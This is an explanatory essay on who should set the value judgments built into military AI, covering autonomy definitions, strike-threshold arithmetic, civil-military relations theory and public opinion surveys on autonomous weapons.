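# Whose values should govern military AI: the public, the officer corps or engineers?

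## Where value judgments enter a military AI system

Military AI is software that does work in the armed forces that used to require human perception or judgment. Much of this work is routine, such as sorting intelligence, planning deliveries and handling paperwork. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) classify the uses by whether a system takes a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision people have handed over to it.

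Most of the argument concerns systems that score high on both, and governments are now creating institutions for them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new American command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. In November 2026, 128 states at a UN conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) described the deal as well short of the binding ban many states wanted.

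Any machine that picks out targets needs rules on matters such as how certain an identification must be before it strikes. People in several offices set these rules, sometimes years before the weapon is used, and often as a number or a test criterion that few outsiders will ever see.

### Autonomy and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same one. Since the early 1990s, for example, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars without a crew member choosing them.

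The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a stored description of a type of target. So the person cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

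The definition doesn't require AI. Landmines and missile interceptors fit it, which is one reason Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it too broad to be much use in debate without refinements. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that adds the capability to cause loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the category enough, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American definitions depend mainly on what the operator does, and much less on how sophisticated the machine is.

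A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program might scan drone footage overnight and give a targeting officer a ranked list of buildings that may be command posts. Jungherr and colleagues cite press reports that attribute the unprecedented number of targets the United States hit in Iran in 2026 to AI-enabled target selection. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns that people may rely too heavily on the output of such software. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) wants states to consider whether decision support needs separate international talks.

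With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, a drone circles a tank, sends a picture and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it, but need not approve each attack. The close-in guns that defend ships against incoming missiles usually work this way, because the crew has no time to approve each shot. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase never appeared in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the policy's 2023 revision.

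The same drone can operate with a human supervising its attacks or approving each one. Anduril, an American defense contractor, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", the term for supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to argue that a weapon's autonomy depends on both engineering and a military's choices.

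### One drone, from requirement to operator

Suppose an army wants a small drone that can recognize enemy supply trucks behind the front and destroy them.

Value judgments first enter a military AI system through its written requirements, which are mostly the work of officers. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, assesses requirements and their performance parameters, and commanders in the field identify the needs behind them. If officers require a drone to find nine in ten military trucks but set no limit on false alarms, they have decided, before anyone writes code, that missing a military truck is worse than destroying a civilian one. Choosing trucks as targets is also a value judgment, because a utility truck carrying soldiers looks much like one carrying a fleeing family, whereas an enemy submarine's signature seldom resembles a merchant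 ship's. The ICRC wants a treaty that would limit the targets of autonomous weapon systems to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

Engineers also choose the training data, the labeled images from which the software learns what a target looks like. In doing so, they decide who and what will count as a target. For example, if a labeler must classify a photograph of a pickup with six men in the back as "military" or "civilian", an engineer has decided whether "unclear" is also an option. Some distinctions may not be visible in the images at all. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can look alike to a sensor. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection from attack while doing so if he means to help the enemy, but keeps it if he steals only for personal gain.

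Model behavior is what the finished software does with what it detects. Where the requirement leaves the choice open, engineers decide whether a drone that has lost its radio link returns home or continues its mission, and how it responds to a truck that it rates 85 percent likely to be a target. They can also let a commander adjust that last setting, but whoever chooses it is weighing wrongful strikes against missed ones.

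The army will probably buy the software, so company executives and lawyers negotiate the contract with procurement officials. The company may require customers to follow a usage policy that prohibits some uses of its models. The government may instead insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the usage policy. The question of whether a supplier's moral objections still count after the sale became public in the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

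Testing a military AI system requires a judgment about how much failure is tolerable. The U.S. Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements (strikes on people or things that nobody meant to target) "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging. Defense officials and test engineers have to decide what counts as acceptable. Whoever picks the test site in effect helps decide this too, because a drone's flawless record on an empty desert range is little evidence of how it would perform on a road full of refugees.

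Rules of engagement are the orders that tell service members when they may use force. Political leaders and senior commanders set them with their lawyers, and one value judgment they make is how certain forces must be before they strike. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, the White House in 2013 required "near certainty", both about the target and about the absence of civilian casualties. Leaders can change these standards without changing a treaty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, regard such standards as policy, which may require more than the law does. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* similarly argues that relaxing one of the 2013 conditions from "near" to "reasonable" certainty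 does not by itself raise concern under the law of armed conflict.

The non-combatant casualty cutoff value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that this kind of numerical reasoning often overshadows humanitarian concerns, and that the speed and scale of decision-support systems threaten to make the problem worse.

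The operator makes the last decision, about a particular truck, if earlier decisions left that to a person at all. With a human in the loop, the operator can refuse a target that the software offers but never sees the trucks it passed over. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon system sets the type of target and often will not know which object the weapon strikes, or where. An operator can also approve a target without having meaningful control. For Jungherr and colleagues, control is meaningful only if the person understands what the system is doing, can follow it in real time, can step in, and can answer for the outcome.

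In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. Pentagon policy does not make clear whether the commander's approval still extends to a lone tank half hidden in a wood nearby.

### The arithmetic of a strike threshold

Of all these settings, the score at which the drone may fire is the easiest to write down exactly. Let p be the probability that the truck is a lawful target, Cw the cost of a wrongful strike and Cm the cost of a missed threat. If the drone strikes, the strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it holds fire, a real threat escapes with probability p, so the expected cost is p × Cm. Striking has the lower expected cost when

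(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm.

Collecting the terms in p gives Cw < p × (Cw + Cm), and therefore

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. It depends only on the ratio of Cw to Cm, so a threshold t implies that Cw / Cm = t / (1 − t). Someone who sets the threshold at 0.95 treats a wrongful strike as 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as bad as a missed threat, and someone who sets it at 0.80 treats it as 4 times as bad.

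If 100 trucks each have a 0.90 probability of being lawful targets, about 90 are lawful targets and 10 are not. Each missed threat counts as one unit of harm. For a commander who holds the 19-to-1 view, striking all the trucks causes 10 × 19 = 190 units of harm and sparing them all causes 90, so the drone should hold fire. On the 4-to-1 view, striking causes 40 units and sparing still causes 90, so it should attack. The camera, software and trucks are identical in both cases. Small changes to a high threshold also have a large effect on the ratio, which rises from 19 to 99 when the threshold moves from 0.95 to 0.99.

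Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions without the algebra. Schmitt and Schauss describe the law professor Adil Haque's view that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the harm of hitting a civilian by mistake and the military risk of sparing a real enemy. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader, but Haque would want near-certainty for a member of the same group who does only minor paperwork. In the formula, Cm is large for the leader and close to zero for the clerk. Geoffrey Corn, also a law professor, borrows his tiers of certainty from American search-and-seizure law. Reasonable suspicion is enough against enemy troops and their equipment, and the standard rises to something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from active fighting.

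The formula depends on well-calibrated probabilities. Of all the trucks the software scores at 0.95, about 95 in 100 must be lawful targets. If only 80 are, the commander who chose 0.95 is firing on four lawful targets for every unlawful one while believing the ratio is 19 to 1.

Calibration can also fail when the drone moves to a new area. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on imagery in which half the trucks were military. A score of 0.95 then means that a military truck is 19 times as likely as a civilian one to get that score. In a district where the trucks look the same but only one in twenty is military, the odds before looking are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 19 gives even odds, so half the trucks that score 0.95 there are civilian. The formula also leaves out a third option, which is to circle and look again.

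The laws of war also can't be reduced to a ratio between the harm of a missed threat and the harm of a wrongful strike. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But if a missed threat counts as four times as bad as a wrongful strike, the formula recommends attacking whenever p, the probability that the target is lawful, exceeds 0.2, even if the person is most likely a civilian. Haque rules this out by requiring that the evidence that the target is lawful clearly outweigh the evidence that it is not. How much doubt the law allows above that minimum remains unsettled. British doctrine requires treating a person as a civilian only when the doubt is "substantial". Schmitt and Schauss, who write formulas of their own, decline to name a threshold and warn against using the formulas mechanically.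 Nor does p account for bystanders. Even when the target is certainly lawful, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

The ICRC goes further, holding that nobody can reduce the judgment of whether a person is protected to numerical values for a target profile. It has also told the UN that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues instead that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and ignore how militaries develop and deploy these systems. That disagreement is about what the law permits, and on either view, a drone that fires based on a score uses a threshold that somebody chose.

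### The public, service members and engineers

Three groups could make that choice. The public is a country's adult population, which pays for the weapon and in whose name it is used. The public has no direct role at any stage of the drone's life, and its views have influence, if at all, through elections, legislatures and the civilian officials whom elected leaders appoint. Service members are everyone in uniform. Among them, the officer corps, made up of commissioned professional leaders, has the most influence over requirements and helps set rules of engagement, while the operator may well be enlisted. Engineers are the technical staff who build AI for military use at commercial technology firms, AI laboratories or defense contractors. Their influence is greatest over data and model behavior, while their employers' influence is greatest over the contract.

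The groups overlap considerably. Service members are citizens, as are most engineers. Veterans take engineering jobs at contractors, some officers hold engineering degrees and run test programs, and a reservist may write commercial software during the week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security announces an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government, which would increase the overlap. A former drone pilot who now tunes target-recognition software could answer a survey as a citizen, a veteran or an engineer, and how the researcher classifies her affects which group seems to hold her opinions.

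## How researchers study the gap between soldiers and civilians

Scholars of civil-military relations study how armed forces, governments and citizens deal with one another, and they have been sorting people into groups like these for decades. A civil-military gap is a measured difference in values, opinions or experience between the armed forces and civilian society. Most of the research is about subjects other than AI, such as when to go to war and who may serve. It is relevant to military AI because it helps explain when a disagreement between officers and the public threatens democratic control of the armed forces and when it is harmless.

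### What researchers compare

Researchers usually put the same questions to officers and civilians. Some questions are about values, such as whether civilian society would be better off if it adopted more of the military's habits, and others are about policy. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* compared the views of 470 active-duty officers with those of a representative sample of Americans on the proper role of force and the likely causes and costs of future wars. It confirmed parts of the old contrast between a liberal society and a conservative military mind.

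Researchers measure experience by counting people who have served or who know someone who has. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) puts the share of Americans who had served in the wars of the time below 0.5 percent, and cites a sharp decline in familiarity with the military among people under 30. Pollsters measure trust by asking civilians how much confidence they have in the armed forces and repeating the question for years.

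Officers are hard to sample at random, so researchers often survey those they can reach. Results from this kind of convenience sample cannot safely be generalized to the whole officer corps. The findings also depend on which civilians researchers choose for comparison, since officers may differ from the general public but not from civilian leaders, or the reverse.

Finding a solid difference between officers and the public doesn't show what caused it. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, gives the example of officers being more Republican than the population. Military life may have made them so, Republicans may be more likely to join, or another factor, such as region or sex, may influence both party affiliation and the decision to join. The same kinds of explanation would be possible if officers turned out to be less concerned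 than the public about autonomous weapon systems.

### Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver

A country needs an army strong enough to beat its enemies and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorize. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) treated this as the basic puzzle of the field, and the debate still centers on three answers to it.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that two pressures shape a military: the threats it has to meet and the beliefs of the society around it. He expected the two to conflict during the Cold War. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, he believed that American liberalism was too hostile to military power to let the country build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union. He wanted society to become more like the military.

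Huntington proposed that civilians control the military through a bargain he called objective control. He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, with their own expertise, entrance standards and duty to a client. Civilians give officers wide autonomy over operations and tactics, and in return officers stay out of politics and policy. Officers may argue and advise, but they must carry out civilian decisions even when those decisions strongly contradict their military judgment.

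One objection to Huntington is that civilian meddling sometimes works. Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, studied wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill, who involved themselves in operations and even tactics with good results. Blankshain points out that a few selected cases can show that meddling need not hurt, but not that it usually helps. Military AI raises a different problem for Huntington, whose bargain would leave a drone's strike threshold to officers because it looks like a tactical setting. Choosing that threshold means weighing wrongful strikes against missed threats, and it is hard to see why that is a purely military question.

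The sociologist Morris Janowitz wanted the military to change along with society's values and norms. Others have since explained that this might help because soldiers who want roughly what civilians want have little reason to resist them. But joining the military may itself change what people want. Blankshain also observes some tension between asking soldiers to see themselves as ordinary citizens and asking them to form a distinct profession that serves those citizens.

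Huntington and Janowitz both relied on the professionalism of officers to keep them obedient. Feaver found neither model attractive after the Cold War, and he borrowed a replacement from economics. In his principal-agent account, elected civilians (the principal) delegate a job to the military (the agent). Both want national security but may disagree about how to achieve it, and the military knows more about the work than the civilians do.

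An agent works when he does the job as asked and shirks when he substitutes his own preferences. Even an energetic general can shirk in this sense, by stalling, leaking to the press, or presenting the options so that only his favorite looks sensible. Whether he does so depends on what he would gain, how likely civilians are to find out, and whether they would then punish him. Monitoring raises the odds of detection, but it takes time and money, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that principals, in this case the civilians, monitor less intrusively as the cost rises.

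Suppose elected leaders require a human in the loop for every drone attack, and a commander thinks the rule slows attacks too much. He could technically comply by giving one operator so many targets that she approves each in two seconds. Civilians would discover this only if someone recorded the approval times and someone else read the records.

Feaver also argues on moral grounds that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong". They may overrule officers who know more than they do, even if they turn out to be mistaken, because voters can remove civilian leaders but not generals. Officers may object in private and, when asked, give Congress their own view under oath. Feaver thinks that even resigning in protest would damage civilian control if it became an accepted practice.

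Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, rejected this. He argued that an officer must disobey even a legal order if it is immoral, by which he meant likely to harm the country, the military or subordinates without a clearly greater benefit. Richard Kohn, a historian, replied that the American military has no moral autonomy. Milburn's test is loose, since almost any bad policy could fail it. But Kohn's answer offers little help to an officer lawfully ordered to deploy a weapon she expects to kill the wrong people.

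### The Triangle Institute survey

In 1997, when fewer than a third of the members of Congress were veterans, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that he wanted to prevent "a chasm" between the military and civilian worlds. Feaver and Kohn set out to measure this gap in a survey that their Triangle Institute for Security Studies ran in 1998 and 1999. It is still the field's main reference point. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 members of the public, a group of civilian leaders, and a convenience sample of 2,901 active-duty officers and cadets.

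The officers were more conservative than the civilian leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap* reported that 64 percent of the officers were Republicans and 76 percent opposed letting gay men and lesbians serve openly, which most of the civilian leaders favored. The officers also thought civilian society could benefit from some of the military's values.

On the question of who should be in charge, the gap ran the other way.

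| Triangle Institute survey, 1998–99 | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, not civilians, should have the final say on using force | 7.9% | 44.4% |
| The military may publicly criticize senior civilian officials | 12.4% | 33.7% |
| The military may publicly advocate the military policies it thinks best | 67.9% | 86.2% |
| Service members may express political views like any other citizen | 39.7% | 83.7% |

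In the survey, the officers were more committed to civilian control than the civilians were. But answering a survey is easy, and an officer who learned the approved answer at an academy may still be slow to carry out civilian orders.

Many policymakers and senior officers were irritated by the findings or dismissed them, according to The National Interest's *Why the Gap Matters*. Cohen, who had warned of the chasm, now said that the country naturally demands higher standards of people in uniform. Feaver and Kohn, in *Soldiers and Civilians*, found no crisis but saw cause for concern.

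*Twice the Citizen* examines one such concern using responses from the same officers, as well as from 275 veterans polled in 2014 and 770 West Point cadets questioned in 2020. It argues that officers who feel superior to civilian society are more willing to constrain civilian leaders. They might bypass the leaders and appeal to the public, insist that the leaders follow military advice, or claim whole areas of policy for the military alone.

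The public has since moved further from the principle of civilian control. In June 2021, Krebs and Ralston asked 913 Americans many of the questions the Triangle Institute had used (*More Deferential but Also More Political*, 2021). The share who thought civilians should have the final say on using force had fallen from 53 to 43 percent, despite two decades of wars that went badly.

### Force and casualties

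In *Choosing your battles*, Feaver and Gelpi (2011) drew largely on the Triangle Institute data. They found that civilian leaders were more willing than officers to use the military for newer purposes, such as protecting human rights abroad, while officers preferred the traditional work of deterring and fighting rival states. Civilian leaders who had never served were also more willing to use force in small steps, whereas officers wanted it used decisively or not at all.

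In the debate over invading Iraq, top officers seemed reluctant, and the most hawkish people in government were civilians who had not served. Feaver and Gelpi trace this pattern back to at least 1816. It is a reason not to assume that officers will want looser limits on military AI than civilians do.

They also argued that Americans do not abandon a war as soon as soldiers start dying. *Casualty Aversion*, a Naval War College paper, reports similar research that found people weigh the losses against the benefits and the chances of success, and take cues from political leaders. Yet politicians and senior officers still act as if the public will not tolerate casualties. If they misjudge the public this way, they may also overestimate how much risk to civilians the public would accept from a drone that protects American soldiers.

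### Schake, Mattis and the trust figures

Kori Schake, a former White House and Pentagon official, and James Mattis, a retired Marine general who later became defense secretary, returned to the subject in *Warriors & Citizens* (2016), using surveys run by the polling firm YouGov. They found that Americans admired the military without knowing much about it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Disconnect Beneath the Praise for U.S. Military* (2016), 88 percent were proud of the men and women who serve, but more than half didn't know or had no opinion on some basic questions about the military.

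In 2013 the pollsters asked how a president should run a war. The most popular answer, at 41 percent, was Huntington's bargain, in which the president manages the broad objectives and leaves the details to the generals. Another 18 percent wanted the president basically to follow the generals' advice, and 5 percent wanted him to direct the details himself. Schake and Mattis concluded that the public understood the principles behind the American system well.

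That reading is probably too generous, because the question didn't ask who should prevail when the president and the generals disagree. The answers also depended on who was president. Under Barack Obama, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats chose following the generals. When researchers asked again in 2019, under Donald Trump, 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats did. Many people seem to support giving generals power when they distrust the president, which is a poor basis for a lasting rule about who controls a weapon.

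The best recent series on trust comes from the Ronald Reagan Institute, a conservative policy organization, which asks Americans how much trust and confidence they have in the military. Its *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) covered 2,507 adults and includes the earlier results. The share answering "a great deal" fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 45 percent by late 2021, then stayed between 45 and 51 percent through 2025, when it was 49 percent. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reported that the share was 41 percent in November 2026.

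The military is still the most trusted institution in the Ronald Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), but confidence in it differs by party. KPRC AM 950's *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that 58 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats have a great deal of confidence in the military, and 54 percent of all respondents said Trump's performance as commander-in-chief had lowered theirs. Part of the decline may therefore be a judgment on the president. The measured level of confidence also depends on the pollster. In 2018, the General Social Survey, a long-running academic study, found that 60 percent had a great deal of confidence, ten points below the Reagan Institute's figure for that year.

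### When a gap weakens civilian control

A gap weakens civilian control when officers want something different from civilians and can act on it without much risk of detection or punishment. Differences in taste, religion or party weaken control only if they affect how officers carry out orders. The political scientist Lindsay Cohn, whom Blankshain quotes, lists several supports for civilian control, including low disagreement, competent civilian leaders, effective monitoring and a military culture of obedience. A country where the other supports are strong can maintain civilian control despite a large gap.

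Some gaps between officers and the public strengthen civilian control. In 1998–99, officers were far less likely than the public to want generals to decide whether to go to war, so making officers think like the average citizen would have weakened that control.

Divisions among civilians can do more harm. When the president and Congress disagree, the military tends to side with whichever favors its own view, though it does not disobey orders. Deborah Avant compared the United States with Britain and found that such divisions can make a military less responsive when civilians want it to adapt. New weapons are an obvious place to look for this problem, because Congress controls equipment while the president and the defense secretary control rules of engagement.

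More monitoring doesn't always help. Risa Brooks, a political scientist, argues that strategic planning goes best when civilians dominate and mostly agree with officers, and worst when the two sides disagree and share power. Before the Iraq War of 2003, civilians clearly dominated but disagreed with the officers. Their heavy oversight secured compliance but cut off frank discussion, with mixed results for planning the occupation. Feaver himself later put more weight on the norms that build day-to-day trust between the two sides.

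Feaver noted that a prestigious military is harder to punish, so some loss of public confidence might make civilian control easier. Krebs and Ralston, however, worry that if one party comes to see the generals as political enemies, it may ignore their professional advice and start screening candidates for promotion by their politics.

### The missing engineers

Blankshain describes the field as a triangle of public, government and military. The public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the armed forces. Private engineers are not a separate group in this model. A general survey of a thousand people includes only a handful of them and does not identify them as engineers. A RAND survey that questioned engineers as a separate group is a rare exception.

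The omission of engineers is older than AI, since officers have long bought missiles and radars that they could not have designed. But it matters more when an engineer's choices help determine what counts as a target. Feaver's model assumes that the agent who knows the most is also the one who takes orders. An engineer at a private company may know more about a drone's software than a general or a senator, yet she can quit, and her employer can decline the contract. Neither is under military orders, so it is hard to call these choices shirking. Her employer also answers to shareholders and other customers, whose wishes may have nothing to do with national security.

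Huntington's bargain doesn't fit the engineer either, because she never promised to stay out of politics in exchange for autonomy. She comes from civilian society, as Janowitz would have liked, but from a small and unusual part of it. Her industry also lacks the military's standing with the public. In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, 19 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the tech industry.

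Suppose a senator asks a general why a drone fired on a bus. The general can cite the 0.95 threshold he approved, but he may not know that a software update last month changed how often a score of 0.95 is right. The engineer who wrote the update could explain it, but she reports to a company, not to either of them.

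## What the public accepts and rejects

Researchers have surveyed the general public about military AI far more often than they have surveyed officers or engineers. The widest comparison comes from Jungherr and colleagues, who surveyed 9,000 adults early in 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). They recruited respondents from online panels and did not cover countries fighting a major war, such as Ukraine, or some important developers of military AI, such as Israel.

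### Six uses in nine countries

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three don't. Within each set, the machine takes over more of the work from one use to the next.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal: analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
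| Not lethal: recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Not lethal: controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Lethal: identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Lethal: suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Lethal: detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

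People in all nine countries gave the lowest rating to the autonomous weapon system, which destroys enemy units without human intervention. In most countries, they rated software that identifies targets and software that suggests attack options about equally. Both are decision-support systems, although Jungherr and colleagues label the second "human-in-the-loop". Ratings fell by roughly another half a point when no person made the decision.

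Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public leans toward acceptance, because all 54 average ratings (six uses in nine countries) are above 3.5, which they give as the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is actually 4, but the error matters little because 53 of the averages are also above 4. The exception is the British rating of 3.89 for the autonomous weapon, and sampling error could account for that difference.

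A bigger problem is that an average above the midpoint doesn't mean most people in a country accept the weapon. If 55 people in 100 answer 3 and the other 45 answer 6, most of them find it inappropriate, yet the average is 4.35, slightly higher than the American figure for the autonomous weapon.

The averages also leave out everyone who gave no rating, which for the autonomous weapon was 22 percent of Americans and 33 percent of the French. Most of those who rated none of the six uses had chosen "cannot assess". They tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines that kill on their own, so the averages probably overstate the public's acceptance slightly.

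The same respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The American average was 6.05 out of 7, and even in China, where agreement was weakest, it was 5.49. The wording may partly explain why people with this view still gave an autonomous weapon a 4.31. The question describes a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", which could bring to mind a gun shooting down missiles, and it doesn't mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would count for more if the question described an offensive weapon.

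### Who is more supportive

The best predictor of support was a person's opinion of AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI would help in areas such as the economy and government planning, and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Among people alike on everything else in the model, each extra point on that score went with 0.45 more points of average support across the six military uses.

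Hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, came second at 0.17 per point. Principled opposition to machines that kill on their own had a coefficient of about zero (−0.01). Five of the six uses don't involve such machines, which makes this result less surprising. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the autonomous weapon alone, stronger principled opposition clearly predicted lower ratings. A typical increase in that opposition (one standard deviation) lowered the rating by 0.17 points, while a typical increase in perceived AI benefits raised it by 0.74.

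People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents fear AI and therefore want their own side to have it, or that people who think AI is powerful see both more promise and more danger in it. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings on most questions. A survey that questions each person once isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

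Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people within them. Some of the differences fit each country's security situation. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, for example, people who distrusted Russia more supported military AI more.

If opinions of AI in general drive opinions of military AI, support for a weapon could fall because people have come to dislike chatbots or fear for their jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. That shift may affect which uses of military drones voters will tolerate, even though it is unrelated to how well the drones recognize targets.

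### Carpenter, Horowitz and the public conscience

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a legal reason to care about polls. Under the Martens Clause, a part of the laws of war dating from the Hague Conventions, states must consider the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty rule settles whether a weapon is lawful. Human Rights Watch cited the clause when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

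In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov poll to ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and why. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 study by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues, puts opposition in her poll at about 55 percent. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that "strong opposition" was the most common answer and that people who were unsure leaned toward caution.

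Carpenter also found that service members, veterans and their families were even more opposed than civilians. The evidence for this is limited, because her article gives no percentages or sample sizes for these groups. Only about half a percent of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five. The finding probably reflects the views of veterans and relatives much more than those of people now serving.

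When people explained their views, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly said they wanted to protect American troops or national security. Hardly any argued that the weapons might lead to fewer war crimes. Three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One opponent wrote that "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Very few mentioned a robot uprising, so by their own account science fiction doesn't seem to explain much of the opposition.

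Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, doubted that the opposition was so firm. For a 2016 paper, he asked some Americans a question much like Carpenter's, and 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support was higher when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

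Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, that he had led people to the answer by giving them scenarios with reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to dislike them, such as civilian deaths or a malfunction. She cited research by Sarah Kreps, which found that many polls about ordinary drones inflated support because their questions were worded as if strikes were legal and effective. Carpenter's deeper objection was that conscience is supposed to hold people back even when something looks useful, so counting how many people accept a weapon after being told it is useful doesn't measure conscience.

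Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, and that in real life they will form their opinions while politicians, officers and campaigners argue about them. A question without context has its own flaw, he said, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to this one too. Because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, he had left out a scenario in which autonomous weapons performed worse. Carpenter still disagreed. In a comment below his post, she wrote that the law calls for weighing military need against humanity, but his questions had people consider only military need.

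Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens Clause, because a person's moral view is still relevant even if a pollster can talk him out of it. But Horowitz's result is more useful for predicting what a public would tolerate in a war, when the government will supply the context.

### What changes people's minds

Rosendorf and colleagues studied the reasons for the opposition. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and has two drones, one for which a human pilot picks the target and one for which a computer program does. The researchers asked which drone the commander should use.

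When the scenario gave no error rates, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When it said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one about doubled. When the human-piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose a further tenfold. If the other variables in the statistical model make little difference, the share choosing the autonomous drone rose from 7 percent to roughly 13 percent and then 60 percent. Raising the human-piloted drone's error rate much higher had no clear further effect, so a sizable minority still preferred a human pilot who would kill more civilians by mistake.

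The researchers showed the version without error rates to another 300 people and asked them to guess the risks. On average, they put the chance of a mistake at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Much of the initial aversion may therefore come from a belief that the autonomous drone is more likely to make a mistake. That belief doesn't explain all of it, because people who thought the risks were equal still leaned toward the human pilot.

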